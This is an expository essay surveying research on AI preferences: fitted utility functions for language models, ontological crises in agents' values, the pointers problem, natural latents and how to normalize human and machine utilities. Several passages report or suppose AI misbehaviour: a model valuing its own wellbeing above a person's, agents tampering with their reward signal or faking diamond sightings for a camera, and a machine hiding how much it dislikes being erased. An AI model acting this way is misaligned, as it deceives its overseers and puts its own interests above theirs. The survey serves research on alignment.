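Choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, gives little reason to prefer the first account over the other two. One way to measure simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the theory. The second account is the first with two minus signs added, so their programs are almost the same length. The third account needs little more than the policy itself, and every account has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the third.

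The true account of an imperfect agent will often be longer than all three. To describe a person correctly, the program has to record what they want and which of their actions are mistakes, and that distinction adds length without changing any prediction. For example, the three-year-olds who pointed at five treats and received two may want fewer treats, or they may want more and be unable to stop themselves pointing at the larger pile. We believe the second explanation because of what we know about children, not because it is shorter.

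Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how the agent errs. Similarly, the philosopher Donald Davidson thought that interpreting a stranger requires assuming they are mostly reasonable. Researchers who study language models assume that a model's errors are random, so it usually picks the option it ranks higher. If a model reliably picked the option it ranked lower, every utility scale they fitted would reverse its preferences.

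### From forced choices to numbers

In *Utility Engineering*, the study that most later work responds to, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes, asked which one the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B", a format known as a forced choice. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders to estimate how often each model picks each option.

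Because the answers vary, no fixed set of numbers can reproduce them exactly. A random utility model allows for this by letting the utility of each outcome fluctuate from one question to the next. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve, then

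P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Suppose x has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.6, while y has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.8. The denominator is then 1, and the agent picks x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best match the observed answers. The researchers then test the result on pairs they left out of the fitting. If the answers reflect a single ranking, the fitted values should also predict the answers for these pairs.

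Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improves as models get larger. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. In larger models, the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

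Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers derived these exchange rates by fitting a logarithmic curve to the utility of saving different numbers of people, so the rates depend on the choice of curve as well as the answers.

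### How often, and not just which

Researchers tested whether such models have a stable utility function in four studies from 2026. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked at how often a model picks each option, as well as which one it usually picks. They used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

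Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it violates the condition, even though its majority choices still rank A first, B second and C third. If it does so only 40% of the time, its majority choices also form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

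Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people to sacrifice in a driverless-car dilemma, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair under four wordings and in both orders. The researchers then estimated how many violations sampling error alone would cause. With wording and order held fixed, every model had significantly more violations than that on every task.

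This does not necessarily contradict the results of Mazeika and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. If a fitted function predicts that a model will pick A over C 80% of the time, and the model does so only 60% of the time, a test of held-out accuracy still counts the prediction as correct because the model picked A more often. A test for cycles does not detect the error either. The studies also tested different models. Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models, while the largest model that Chawla and colleagues tested has 35 billion parameters, which is small for a language model today.

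Chawla and colleagues also claim that every random utility model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. This is true if the fluctuations follow the same distribution for every option, but the model in *Utility Engineering* lets the spreads differ. Suppose A has an average utility of 2 and B an average of 1, each with a spread of 0.1, while C has an average of 0 and a spread of 10. The agent picks A over B almost every time, B over C 54% of the time, and A over C only 58% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that last figure to be nearly 100%.

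A violation therefore doesn't refute the earlier model, but a cycle would, because in that model the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report a cycle in the driverless-car dilemma. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

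### One ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues think the violations arise because a language model contains several internally consistent rankings and draws one for each answer. As an illustration, their method splits human answers to the driverless-car dilemma into three rankings: one that protects children and pregnant women, with 59% of the weight, one that protects doctors and executives, with 26%, and a smaller third one. Such a mixture usually predicted the language models' answers to held-out pairs as well as or better than a single ranking.

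The mixture can't be the whole explanation, because in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the models violated the condition even though the fitted mixture put essentially all its weight on one ranking. Having several rankings also doesn't necessarily mean a model has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and forty-first in another. The researchers call this structured confusion, and something similar could explain a model's answers to moral questions.

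*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested moral questions more directly. Five models judged which of two short scenarios was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical wellbeing, which makes 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used scenarios at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, so they had 12 complete sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. They could read off the probability that a model gave to each reply, so they didn't have to sample answers.

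In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted every pair, meaning that the model always gave the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 50%. That probability was always at least 90% in only 8 sets. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' rankings are mostly weak or unstable. Still, 36 sets is far more than chance would produce, since deciding all 21 pairs of seven items by coin toss would yield a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts.

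The effect of presentation order is more damaging. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm dropped from the worst violation to the second least serious just because the scenarios swapped places. If the researchers always listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that simply favoured whichever scenario came first could produce a tidy ranking, which would flip when they reversed the sequence.

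When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. *Utility Engineering* also averages over presentation orders, so a utility function that fits those averages well may describe a model's typical answer but not how the model responds to any particular prompt.

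Averaging is sometimes appropriate, though. If a model adds a fixed bonus to whichever option comes first, averaging the two orders cancels the bonus and reveals the underlying ranking. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both order and severity, and rankings might reasonably differ with severity, so their result doesn't show which kind of averaging caused the discrepancy.

They also tested for mixtures of rankings and found that only 13 of the 60 sets were consistent with one. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. So if a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, and it picks A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 98% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 90% of the time fails the test, even though the single ranking A, B, C predicts its choice in each pair at least 90% of the time.

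This explains much of the apparent conflict with Chawla and colleagues. A very decisive model can fail the exact test because of small departures, and a mixture can predict answers better than a single ranking without being exactly right. Chawla and colleagues' mixture model also doesn't separate answers by presentation order, so some of its rankings may reflect differences between prompts. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the sets, four of the five models passed the mixture test, so combining prompts can make a mixture fit even when it doesn't fit any one of them.

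### Utilities that change with the question

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that every language model is a random utility model in one sense. To produce a word or label, a model scores each candidate and then picks one, with each candidate's probability proportional to e^(score/temperature), where temperature controls randomness. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives "A" a score of 2 and "B" a score of 1 picks A about 73% of the time, if we ignore all other replies. The probabilities would be exactly the same if the model added random noise from a certain distribution to each score and picked the highest.

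The scores can therefore serve as utilities for any single question. But the model computes new scores for every prompt, so this is true even if its choices are inconsistent. Like the function over histories, this description fits any set of choices unless each option must keep the same utility from one question to the next.

To see whether utilities stay the same, Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. After correcting for presentation order, they found that every model always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Most models also rarely formed cycles. When a model preferred investment A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C at least 95% of the time in eleven of the models, and 86% of the time in Claude 4.5 Haiku.

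The strength of the preferences was much less stable than their order. When options A and B were the same investment, nine of the twelve models favoured one label by more than 95 to 5 on average. Adding a third investment clearly worse than both originals changed the odds between those two, which it should not do. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean the odds had changed by a factor of about 15.

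A designer who used these models to weigh a small chance of a large gain would need the ratios between utility differences, and those ratios seem to depend on which other options are available.

Within their narrow setting, though, Buchanan and Foster described the models quite well with a simple formula. It gives an investment with expected return μ and standard deviation σ a utility of μ − β(σ² + μ²), where a higher β means a stronger aversion to risk. The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. For Qwen, the utilities are about 4.6 for the safer investment and 8.8 for the riskier one. For Ministral, they are about 3.6 and 0.1. Qwen would therefore usually take the riskier investment, and Ministral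 the safer one.

The researchers also trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β chosen in advance, and report that its choices matched the targets closely. So a designer can sometimes write down a utility function and train a model to follow it, at least when every option consists of two numbers.

Buchanan and Foster used non-reasoning models, and Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off, because both studies relied on the first thing a model outputs. The results therefore apply to immediate responses, and a model that reasons before answering might be more or less consistent.

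### Whether the numbers motivate anything

Even perfectly consistent answers might have little to do with what a model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for a connection in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the standard measurement with seven models, which chose between outcomes in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. In the fourth, they were political policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

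The models then completed four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without knowing which outcome was tied to which entry.

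Across 8,400 pairs, the essay written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, not counting ties. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so this is indistinguishable from chance. The win rate was no higher when the difference in utility was larger, or when the models could reason before writing their essays.

The null result is informative because the judges could recognize better writing and the models could produce it. When told how important it was to do well, the models wrote entries that beat those from the ordinary prompt 76.8% of the time. The prospect of a preferred outcome gave no advantage over that same ordinary prompt. A utility maximizer that ranked the funded outcome above getting nothing, and knew that better writing made it more likely, would have written better.

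The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, but the original questions were hypothetical too, so anyone who dismisses the writing tests for this reason should also be wary of the rankings.

Zhou and Ackerman's own control experiments produced a result that is harder for them to explain. When the prize was funding for something harmful, the models wrote worse than when no prize was mentioned, and their entries won only 40.5% of the time. The researchers chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, not because of their measured utility, so the effect may be a trained reluctance to assist with harm. But a person who works less hard for a cause they oppose is motivated by a preference, and the models behaved much the same way. The experiment casts doubt on whether the fitted rankings capture whatever affects the models' work.

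Zhou and Ackerman also describe an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice on donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Together with the paintings in the museum fire, this suggests that the fitted utilities are most useful for predicting choices and recommendations. A designer needs other evidence to predict how hard a model will work towards an outcome.

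### What a forced choice hides

Like *Utility Engineering*, all four of the 2026 studies required the models to pick one of the options. This makes it very difficult to tell whether a model has incomplete preferences, because an agent that can't rank two options still has to pick one.

The planner in the earlier example can't rank either A (10 hectares of parkland) or A+ (11 hectares) against B (10 kilometres of path). If a researcher forces it to choose, and it always picks the option with more parkland when its two utility functions disagree, it will pick both A and A+ over B every time, just as if it preferred parks.

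The planner's answers are exactly those of a planner with only the first function, 0.6a + 0.4b, because whenever the two functions disagree, the option that scores higher on the first has more parkland. A researcher would recover this function and find that it predicts 100% of held-out choices, although the planner has no preference between many of the options. An assistant that learned from these answers would mistake the planner's habit of choosing more parkland when the functions disagree for one of the planner's values.

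Suppose the planner tosses a coin when it can't rank two options. It picks A+ over A every time, A over B half the time, and A+ over B half the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the planner to pick A+ over B every time. They also show that improving A to A+ doesn't make the planner favor it over B, so by the small improvement test, the researcher can conclude that A and B are not equal.

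But the same rates could come from an agent with no gaps. It might hold two complete rankings, A+ over A over B and B over A+ over A, and draw one at random for each answer. Or it might have a single utility function in which B has the same average utility as A but a far larger spread, which would produce nearly the same rates. We would expect the violations that Chawla and colleagues found if language models had incomplete preferences, but also if they had several rankings or uneven noise. This is why Wang has doubts about behavioural evidence.

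The usual measures of completeness don't show whether an agent can rank its options. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, and find that it increases with size. But an agent that is exactly indifferent between two options would look indecisive even though it has ranked them, while the planner that always favours parkland would look perfectly decisive. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" for the probability that a model replies with one of the labels on offer. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.76 on this measure, which reflects how it formats its answers, not whether it can rank investments.

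Chawla and colleagues note that language models often refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may say that they are picking at random. Their statistical model treats these answers as coin tosses. A refusal could also mean that the language model can't rank the options, but it could equally mean that the model was trained to be cautious about sensitive subjects. An experimenter could allow "no preference" as a third answer and then apply the small improvement test. A language model that was merely unsure might respond like one that couldn't rank the options, so the experimenter would also have to check whether more information changed its answer.

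## Agents whose outcomes are not described in human concepts

The researchers who measured language models' preferences wrote every outcome in English, so they and the models at least shared a list of outcomes. A machine that learns its own model of the world may not share such a list with its designer. If it doesn't, the designer can't just assign numbers to the outcomes on their own list, because the machine's decisions would depend on the outcomes in its model.

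### Carrying a utility function to a new model

The problem can arise within a single machine when it replaces its model of the world with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers know classical physics, so they define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, its utility function has nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an ontology is an agent's account of what the world contains.

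A designer could avoid the crisis by defining utility over the agent's sensor readings, since the possible readings are the same under every model. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with it.

He proposes to translate the utility function instead. A map φ takes each state s in the new model to a probability distribution over the states o in the old one. The new state's utility is then the expected utility of the old states it might correspond to:

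U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over all old states o.

Suppose the parcel machine's old model had only two outcomes, "delivered", worth 1, and "not delivered", worth 0. In its new model, a parcel can reach the customer, stay with a neighbour or get lost. Here are two possible maps, with the probability that each new outcome corresponds to "delivered". Since "delivered" is worth 1 and "not delivered" is worth 0, these probabilities are also the new utilities.

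| New state | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Customer has the parcel | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour has the parcel | 0.5 | 0 |
| Parcel is lost | 0 | 0 |

The machine can leave the parcel with a neighbour, or try again tomorrow with a 30% chance of reaching the customer and a 70% chance of losing the parcel. Trying again scores 0.3 under both maps. Leaving the parcel with the neighbour scores 0.5 under the first map and 0 under the second, so it is the better option only under the first. Both maps match the old utility function on everything it covered.

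The parcel's exact location is known, so the 0.5 represents only uncertainty about whether the word "delivered" applies. By averaging, the formula gives a borderline delivery the same value as a coin toss between a clear delivery and a clear failure. Nothing in the old utility function supports that value judgement.

A cautious designer could keep both maps and let the machine prefer an option only when both maps rank it higher. The machine would then try again if the chance of success was at least 50%, and would have no preference if the chance was above zero but below 50%. An agent that starts with complete preferences can therefore end up with incomplete ones when its model changes.

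De Blanc wants the structure of the two models to determine the map. For each model, he records how every action changes the state and what the agent would observe in each state. He then looks for φ, and for a second map ψ from the old model to the new one, that let each model imitate the other as well as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by using the new model directly. In symbols, he minimizes

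Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ), plus the same terms with the models swapped.

The sum runs over all actions x. In the old and new models, T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ describe how x changes the state, and A₀ and A₁ describe the observations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

He tested this on an agent that models its world as a corridor of four squares, wants to stand at the right end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search program found several maps that no small change would improve. The best of ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, matched the new second and fourth squares with the old second and third, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at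 the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

This was an easy test because the agent can see when it has reached the right end, so practically any good map has to match the ends. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the same map would give the middle square a utility of about 0.5, and it is much less clear that this value is right. Translating an end square to the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the middle square comes back as itself only about 28% of the time, although De Blanc says that the round trip nearly recovers the original state.

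He describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A faster version would still match states that behave alike, even if they differ in value. If neighbours nearly always hand over parcels by the evening, the method will tend to count a parcel left with a neighbour as delivered, though a customer waiting for medicine may not.

### Diamonds and new physics

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, considers a machine with unlimited computing power that has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal was chosen because it seems easy to define, as diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

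Suppose the programmers of a diamond-making machine know about atoms but not about nuclei. The machine's model represents each atom by a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, so the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. Then experiments reveal the nucleus. A person would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons and its electrons all along, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls carrying a goal over to a new model in this way "utility rebinding".

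A machine that can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms can't take that step. The simplest explanation it can form is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera. It will then apply its utility function as written, but to the imagined world that contains the computer, so it will try to increase the amount of diamond there instead of in our world.

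AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every possible computer program as an explanation for what it observes. One of these programs might predict the camera feed perfectly, but the designer would not know which part of the program represented carbon. The designer could reward the agent for seeing diamonds, but the agent could earn that reward by holding pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

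Even successful rebinding leaves open what counts as a diamond. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The definition in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons. This suits someone who wants a hard, clear stone today much better than someone who wants diamonds to last a million years, since half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in under 6,000 years. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have had a view on whether carbon-14 should count. *Diamond maximizer* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people could still dispute even if they knew every fact about a chimpanzee's brain.

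De Blanc's method is a candidate formula for utility rebinding, though it only covers small models with finitely many states. Arbital's claim that nobody has proposed a candidate is therefore too strong.

A commenter on the Arbital page calls the whole problem an artifact of the example, arguing that nobody sensible would define "diamond" by hand in terms of a particular physics. A machine would learn the concept from experience, and could use the same learning process again when its physics changed. This is a strong objection to the story about type-6 objects, and today's language models strengthen it because they learn about diamonds from both jewellers and nuclear physicists. But learning from examples doesn't settle cases that the examples never distinguished. If every example of a delivery ended with the parcel in the customer's hands, the examples don't determine whether a parcel left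 with the neighbour counts as delivered.

The machine could ask its programmers about such cases, but Arbital notes that its concept of a programmer must then also carry over to the new model, since a machine that defined programmers as things made of indivisible atoms would conclude that it had none after learning that atoms can be divided. These problems can arise without new physics, because a machine will probably find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks.

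### Values that refer to things in a model

A person and a machine can also have different models from the start. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth assumes that a person is a perfectly rational maximizer of expected utility, to show that the difficulty doesn't come from human irrationality. The person's utility depends mostly on latent variables, which the person infers rather than directly observes, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Formally, the person picks the action a that maximizes E[u(X) | a], where X includes the latent variables and the expectation comes from the person's own model.

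A machine trying to help this person will repeat the person's mistakes about what will happen if it uses the person's model, but u may have no inputs if the machine uses its own. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Convincing this person that the ghosts are happy would not satisfy the preference, which is about the ghosts themselves, and the machine cannot make ghosts happy because they do not exist.

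Whether the machine can ignore ghosts and look after everything else the person values depends on how the utility function u is written. Suppose one version of u includes the number of happy ghosts and another includes the fraction of ghosts that are happy. If the person believes in a fixed number of ghosts, the two versions lead to the same choices, provided their scales are adjusted to match. In a world without ghosts, the number is zero for every option and doesn't affect the machine's choices, but the fraction is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

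The problem also affects things that do exist. Suppose a machine shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some worlds contain an ongoing genocide, but the person notices it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The machine may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank the machine's actions instead doesn't help much, because people can't foresee most of the consequences. Some actions may not fit the person's model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern one.

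Watching what people choose is no substitute, because someone may care about the happiness of strangers whose lives they will never affect, and this concern will never show up in their choices. Unlike the earlier difficulty in inferring preferences from choices, this one would remain even if people never made mistakes.

Wentworth considers this the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI. Ghosts are a harder case than most, since most of what people value, such as food and their children, exists under any accurate model. People also get through ontological crises. Arbital describes the distress of someone who learns that everything is "only atoms and the void" and can't see where love fits in. Most people who learn this go on loving the same people, so it must be possible to carry values over to a new model. De Blanc suggests studying how humans do it, but nobody has yet turned that into a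 procedure a designer could program. Humans may not all use the same method, since people who stop believing in ghosts differ about what they still owe the dead.

### Could preferences be wholly alien?

The opposite case is a machine that values something for which people have no concept. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) gave a reason to doubt that this makes sense. In *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme*, he rejects the idea that ways of conceiving the world may differ profoundly.

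His argument begins with trying to understand a stranger when we know nothing in advance about the stranger's language or beliefs. In an example from his teacher W. V. Quine, a rabbit runs past and the stranger shouts "Gavagai!" The word may well mean "rabbit" if the stranger believes he has seen a rabbit, but it probably means something else if he believes he has seen his dead uncle. We can't work out either what he means or what he believes without already knowing the other.

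Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. We assume that the stranger is broadly logical, and that in simple cases he believes what we would believe in his place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that he thought no interpretation could begin without this principle. Anyone who succeeds in attributing beliefs and desires to a stranger has therefore already found much agreement with him. If every attempt fails, Davidson takes this as evidence that the stranger has no language, and he thinks that a creature without a language has no beliefs or desires either. On his view, a machine that seemed to have wholly alien preferences would have no preferences at all.

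Even if the argument is sound, it rules out very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* warns against summarizing the principle of charity as maximizing agreement, because an interpreter should attribute false beliefs whenever the evidence makes them likely. The agreement Davidson needs is mostly about ordinary surroundings, and a machine that wants only paperclips can easily share our beliefs about those, such as where the wire is.

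Davidson also accepted that several interpretations can fit someone's behaviour equally well, and he compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Switching between those scales never changes which of two days is warmer. The comparison is less reassuring for a designer who has to translate a utility function, because switching between the two maps for the parcel machine changes what should be done with the parcel.

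Several philosophers reject the argument itself. Sankey (*In defence of untranslatability*, 1990) objects that understanding a language doesn't require translating it. Bilingual people can understand a foreign expression that has no equivalent in their first language, and if understanding always required translation, no child could learn a first language. He adds that translation usually fails for only part of a language. Chemists once believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and they spoke of "dephlogisticated air". No term in the modern theory of oxygen has the same meaning, though the old phrase sometimes referred to oxygen. Historians learn what the phrase meant from the rest of the theory. People might learn a machine's concept in the same way, and could then use it to write a utility function.

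They might also be unable to learn it. Thomas Nagel pointed out that a person with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old can't grasp some things that other adults can, and that there could be beings as far above us as we are above that person. Edward (2009) replies in *Nagel on Conceivability* that this only shows why the idea is intuitive, and that Nagel never addresses philosophers' reasons for rejecting it.

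Edward's own example is better. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow the explanation, and tests show that this child never will. The explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as king and move. A preference could be beyond us in the same way if it combined familiar concepts in a pattern too complicated for any human to follow.

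The weakest step in Davidson's argument is the inference that if we can't interpret a creature, it has nothing to interpret, since the failure might be ours. With a machine, we may also have more to go on than its behaviour. A machine might control ten thousand lamps and always adjust them to lower the value of a long, fixed polynomial in their brightnesses. An engineer who reads the polynomial can calculate which of any two settings the machine prefers and predict its choices, without any idea of what the preferred settings have in common. Davidson could fairly reply that the engineer and the machine share the concept of brightness. But the engineer can learn almost nothing from this shared concept about whether a world full of such lamps would be worth living in. So even if wholly alien preferences are impossible, a machine can have preferences that no human concept sums up.

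### Do different learners find the same concepts?

Wentworth himself suggests a reason to be more optimistic. Trees are a repeating pattern, so examining one tells you something about the others. Even an alien or an AI with a radically different model could notice this pattern, because it helps with prediction. More generally, according to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners in the same world will tend to arrive at many of the same high-level concepts. If the hypothesis is true, much of what people value will have a counterpart in a machine's model, and the designer's job is to find it.

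*Natural Latents* (2025) sets out mathematical conditions under which one agent can be sure of translating a latent variable into another agent's model. Roughly, a latent variable is natural over two parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

- It accounts for everything the two parts reveal about each other. Once you know the variable, seeing one part tells you nothing more about the other.
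- Either part alone is enough to work out its value.

If you toss a bent coin in two runs of 10,000 and already know how often it lands heads in the long run, the first run doesn't help you predict the second. You can also estimate that rate from either run to within about one percentage point. The coin's bias therefore comes very close to meeting both conditions, and any agent that uses one run to predict the other has to keep track of the bias in some form.

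The paper shows that the conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation. It also gives informal reasons to expect learners to find variables that meet them. A system that can pass along only a little information will tend to keep the smallest variable that links the things it needs to predict. A system with unreliable inputs will tend to track whatever many inputs reveal separately.

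This could help with the diamond machine, because a designer who ties a goal to a natural latent variable can expect a later theory to contain a counterpart, as long as the old theory correctly predicted the relevant parts of the world. Chemists in 1900 could identify carbon by how it reacted or by how much it weighed in compounds, and each test predicted the result of the other. The concept behind both tests survived the discovery of the nucleus. Carbon-14 is the exception. It reacts like ordinary carbon but weighs more, so the two tests give different results, and the guarantee fails in the case that the programmers would have found hard to decide.

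People also value things that leave few traces. Someone may care whether a coin is the one their grandfather carried, but 20,000 tosses won't reveal this, so an agent that predicts the tosses perfectly may have no counterpart for that fact. An agent is more likely to have a counterpart for a stranger's happiness, because the stranger's face, voice and diary can each reveal it, even to someone who never meets the stranger. Even when the guarantee applies, it establishes only that a translation exists, so the two agents still have to work out which word goes with which variable.

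*Natural Latents* is a work of mathematics, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks converge on the same concepts. One common way to compare two networks is to show both the same pictures and check whether pictures that are close together in one network's internal representation are also close together in the other's. Researchers can compare a network with people similarly, using human ratings of similarity or recordings of brain activity. Close agreement is some evidence for the hypothesis, because it suggests that a designer could find the machine's version of "tree". The evidence is weaker if both networks learned from the same human pictures and text, since they may have picked up human categories from the data rather than from the world.

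A high score can also hide a failure to make the distinctions that matter most. Suppose researchers compare two networks on 100 pictures, which form 4,950 pairs. One picture shows a smile of pleasure and another shows a grimace of pain that looks very similar. If one network distinguishes these two faces and the other treats them as identical, the networks could still match exactly on the remaining 4,949 pairs. The score would be almost perfect, even though the second network has no counterpart for the difference between pleasure and pain. A designer would learn more by choosing pairs that differ only in something people value and checking whether the machine's model distinguishes them.

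## Putting human and artificial preferences on one scale

Suppose a human and a machine each have a utility function over the same list of outcomes. A designer who wants to serve both has to decide how much each one's preferences count. The designer could add the two functions, but the result would depend on the units chosen for each, and neither party's preferences determine those units.

Take the earlier example of a shared budget that can pay for X or Y, and add a third option, Z. X funds the human's project, Y the machine's, and Z a joint project. The human's utilities for X, Y and Z are 1, 0 and 0.4, and the machine's are 0, 1 and 0.7. Multiplying the machine's numbers by a positive scale factor k doesn't change its preferences, but it does change the totals:

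| Scale factor k | X | Y | Z | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 | X |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | Z |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.4 | Y |

Z wins when k is between 6/7 (about 0.86) and 4/3 (about 1.33). Below that range X wins, and above it Y wins.

If we set k to 1, we claim that the machine gains as much from getting Y instead of X as the human gains from getting X instead of Y. This compares utility differences, which *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes from comparing utility levels. Adding utilities requires comparing only differences. Helping whoever is worse off requires comparing levels, so the zero of each scale matters too. If we add 5 to all the machine's numbers, the ranking of outcomes by total utility stays the same, but the machine now seems better off than the human in every outcome.

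### Rules that use only the numbers

A normalization rule calculates k from the utility functions themselves. The simplest rule gives each party's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. The utilities in the example already use this scale, so k is 1 and the rule selects Z.

We can add a fourth outcome, W, in which someone erases the machine. It is worth −9 to the machine and 0 to the human. The machine's utilities now span 10 points, so rescaling them gives 0 for W, 0.9 for X, 0.97 for Z and 1 for Y. The totals are 1.9 for X, 1.37 for Z, 1 for Y and 0 for W. X wins, although neither party's preferences among X, Y and Z have changed.

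If W might actually happen, one could reasonably defend this by saying that each party has a fixed amount of influence and the machine uses most of its share to avoid W. But if nobody would ever choose W, the machine gives up its influence over the budget and gets nothing for it. The rule also gives the machine a reason to hide how much it dislikes W, since it would then get Z instead of X.

Other rules use averages. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, an essay on the formally similar problem of comparing moral theories, describes one that makes the gap between the best outcome and the average of all outcomes the same for each party. This gap is what a party would gain by getting its favourite outcome instead of a random one. With only X, Y and Z on the list, the gap is 0.53 for the human and 0.43 for the machine. Making the gaps equal sets k to about 1.23, and Z wins narrowly.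 But if we split X into "X, announced on Monday" and "X, announced on Tuesday", a difference that neither party cares about, the averages change, k falls to about 0.70, and X wins.

Normalization by variance gives each party's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For X, Y and Z, the variance is about 0.169 for the human and 0.176 for the machine, so k is the square root of 0.169/0.176, or about 0.98, and Z wins. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that this rule has the best claim to give everyone "equal say". It also handles duplicates better here, because Z still wins however many copies of X, Y and Z we list.

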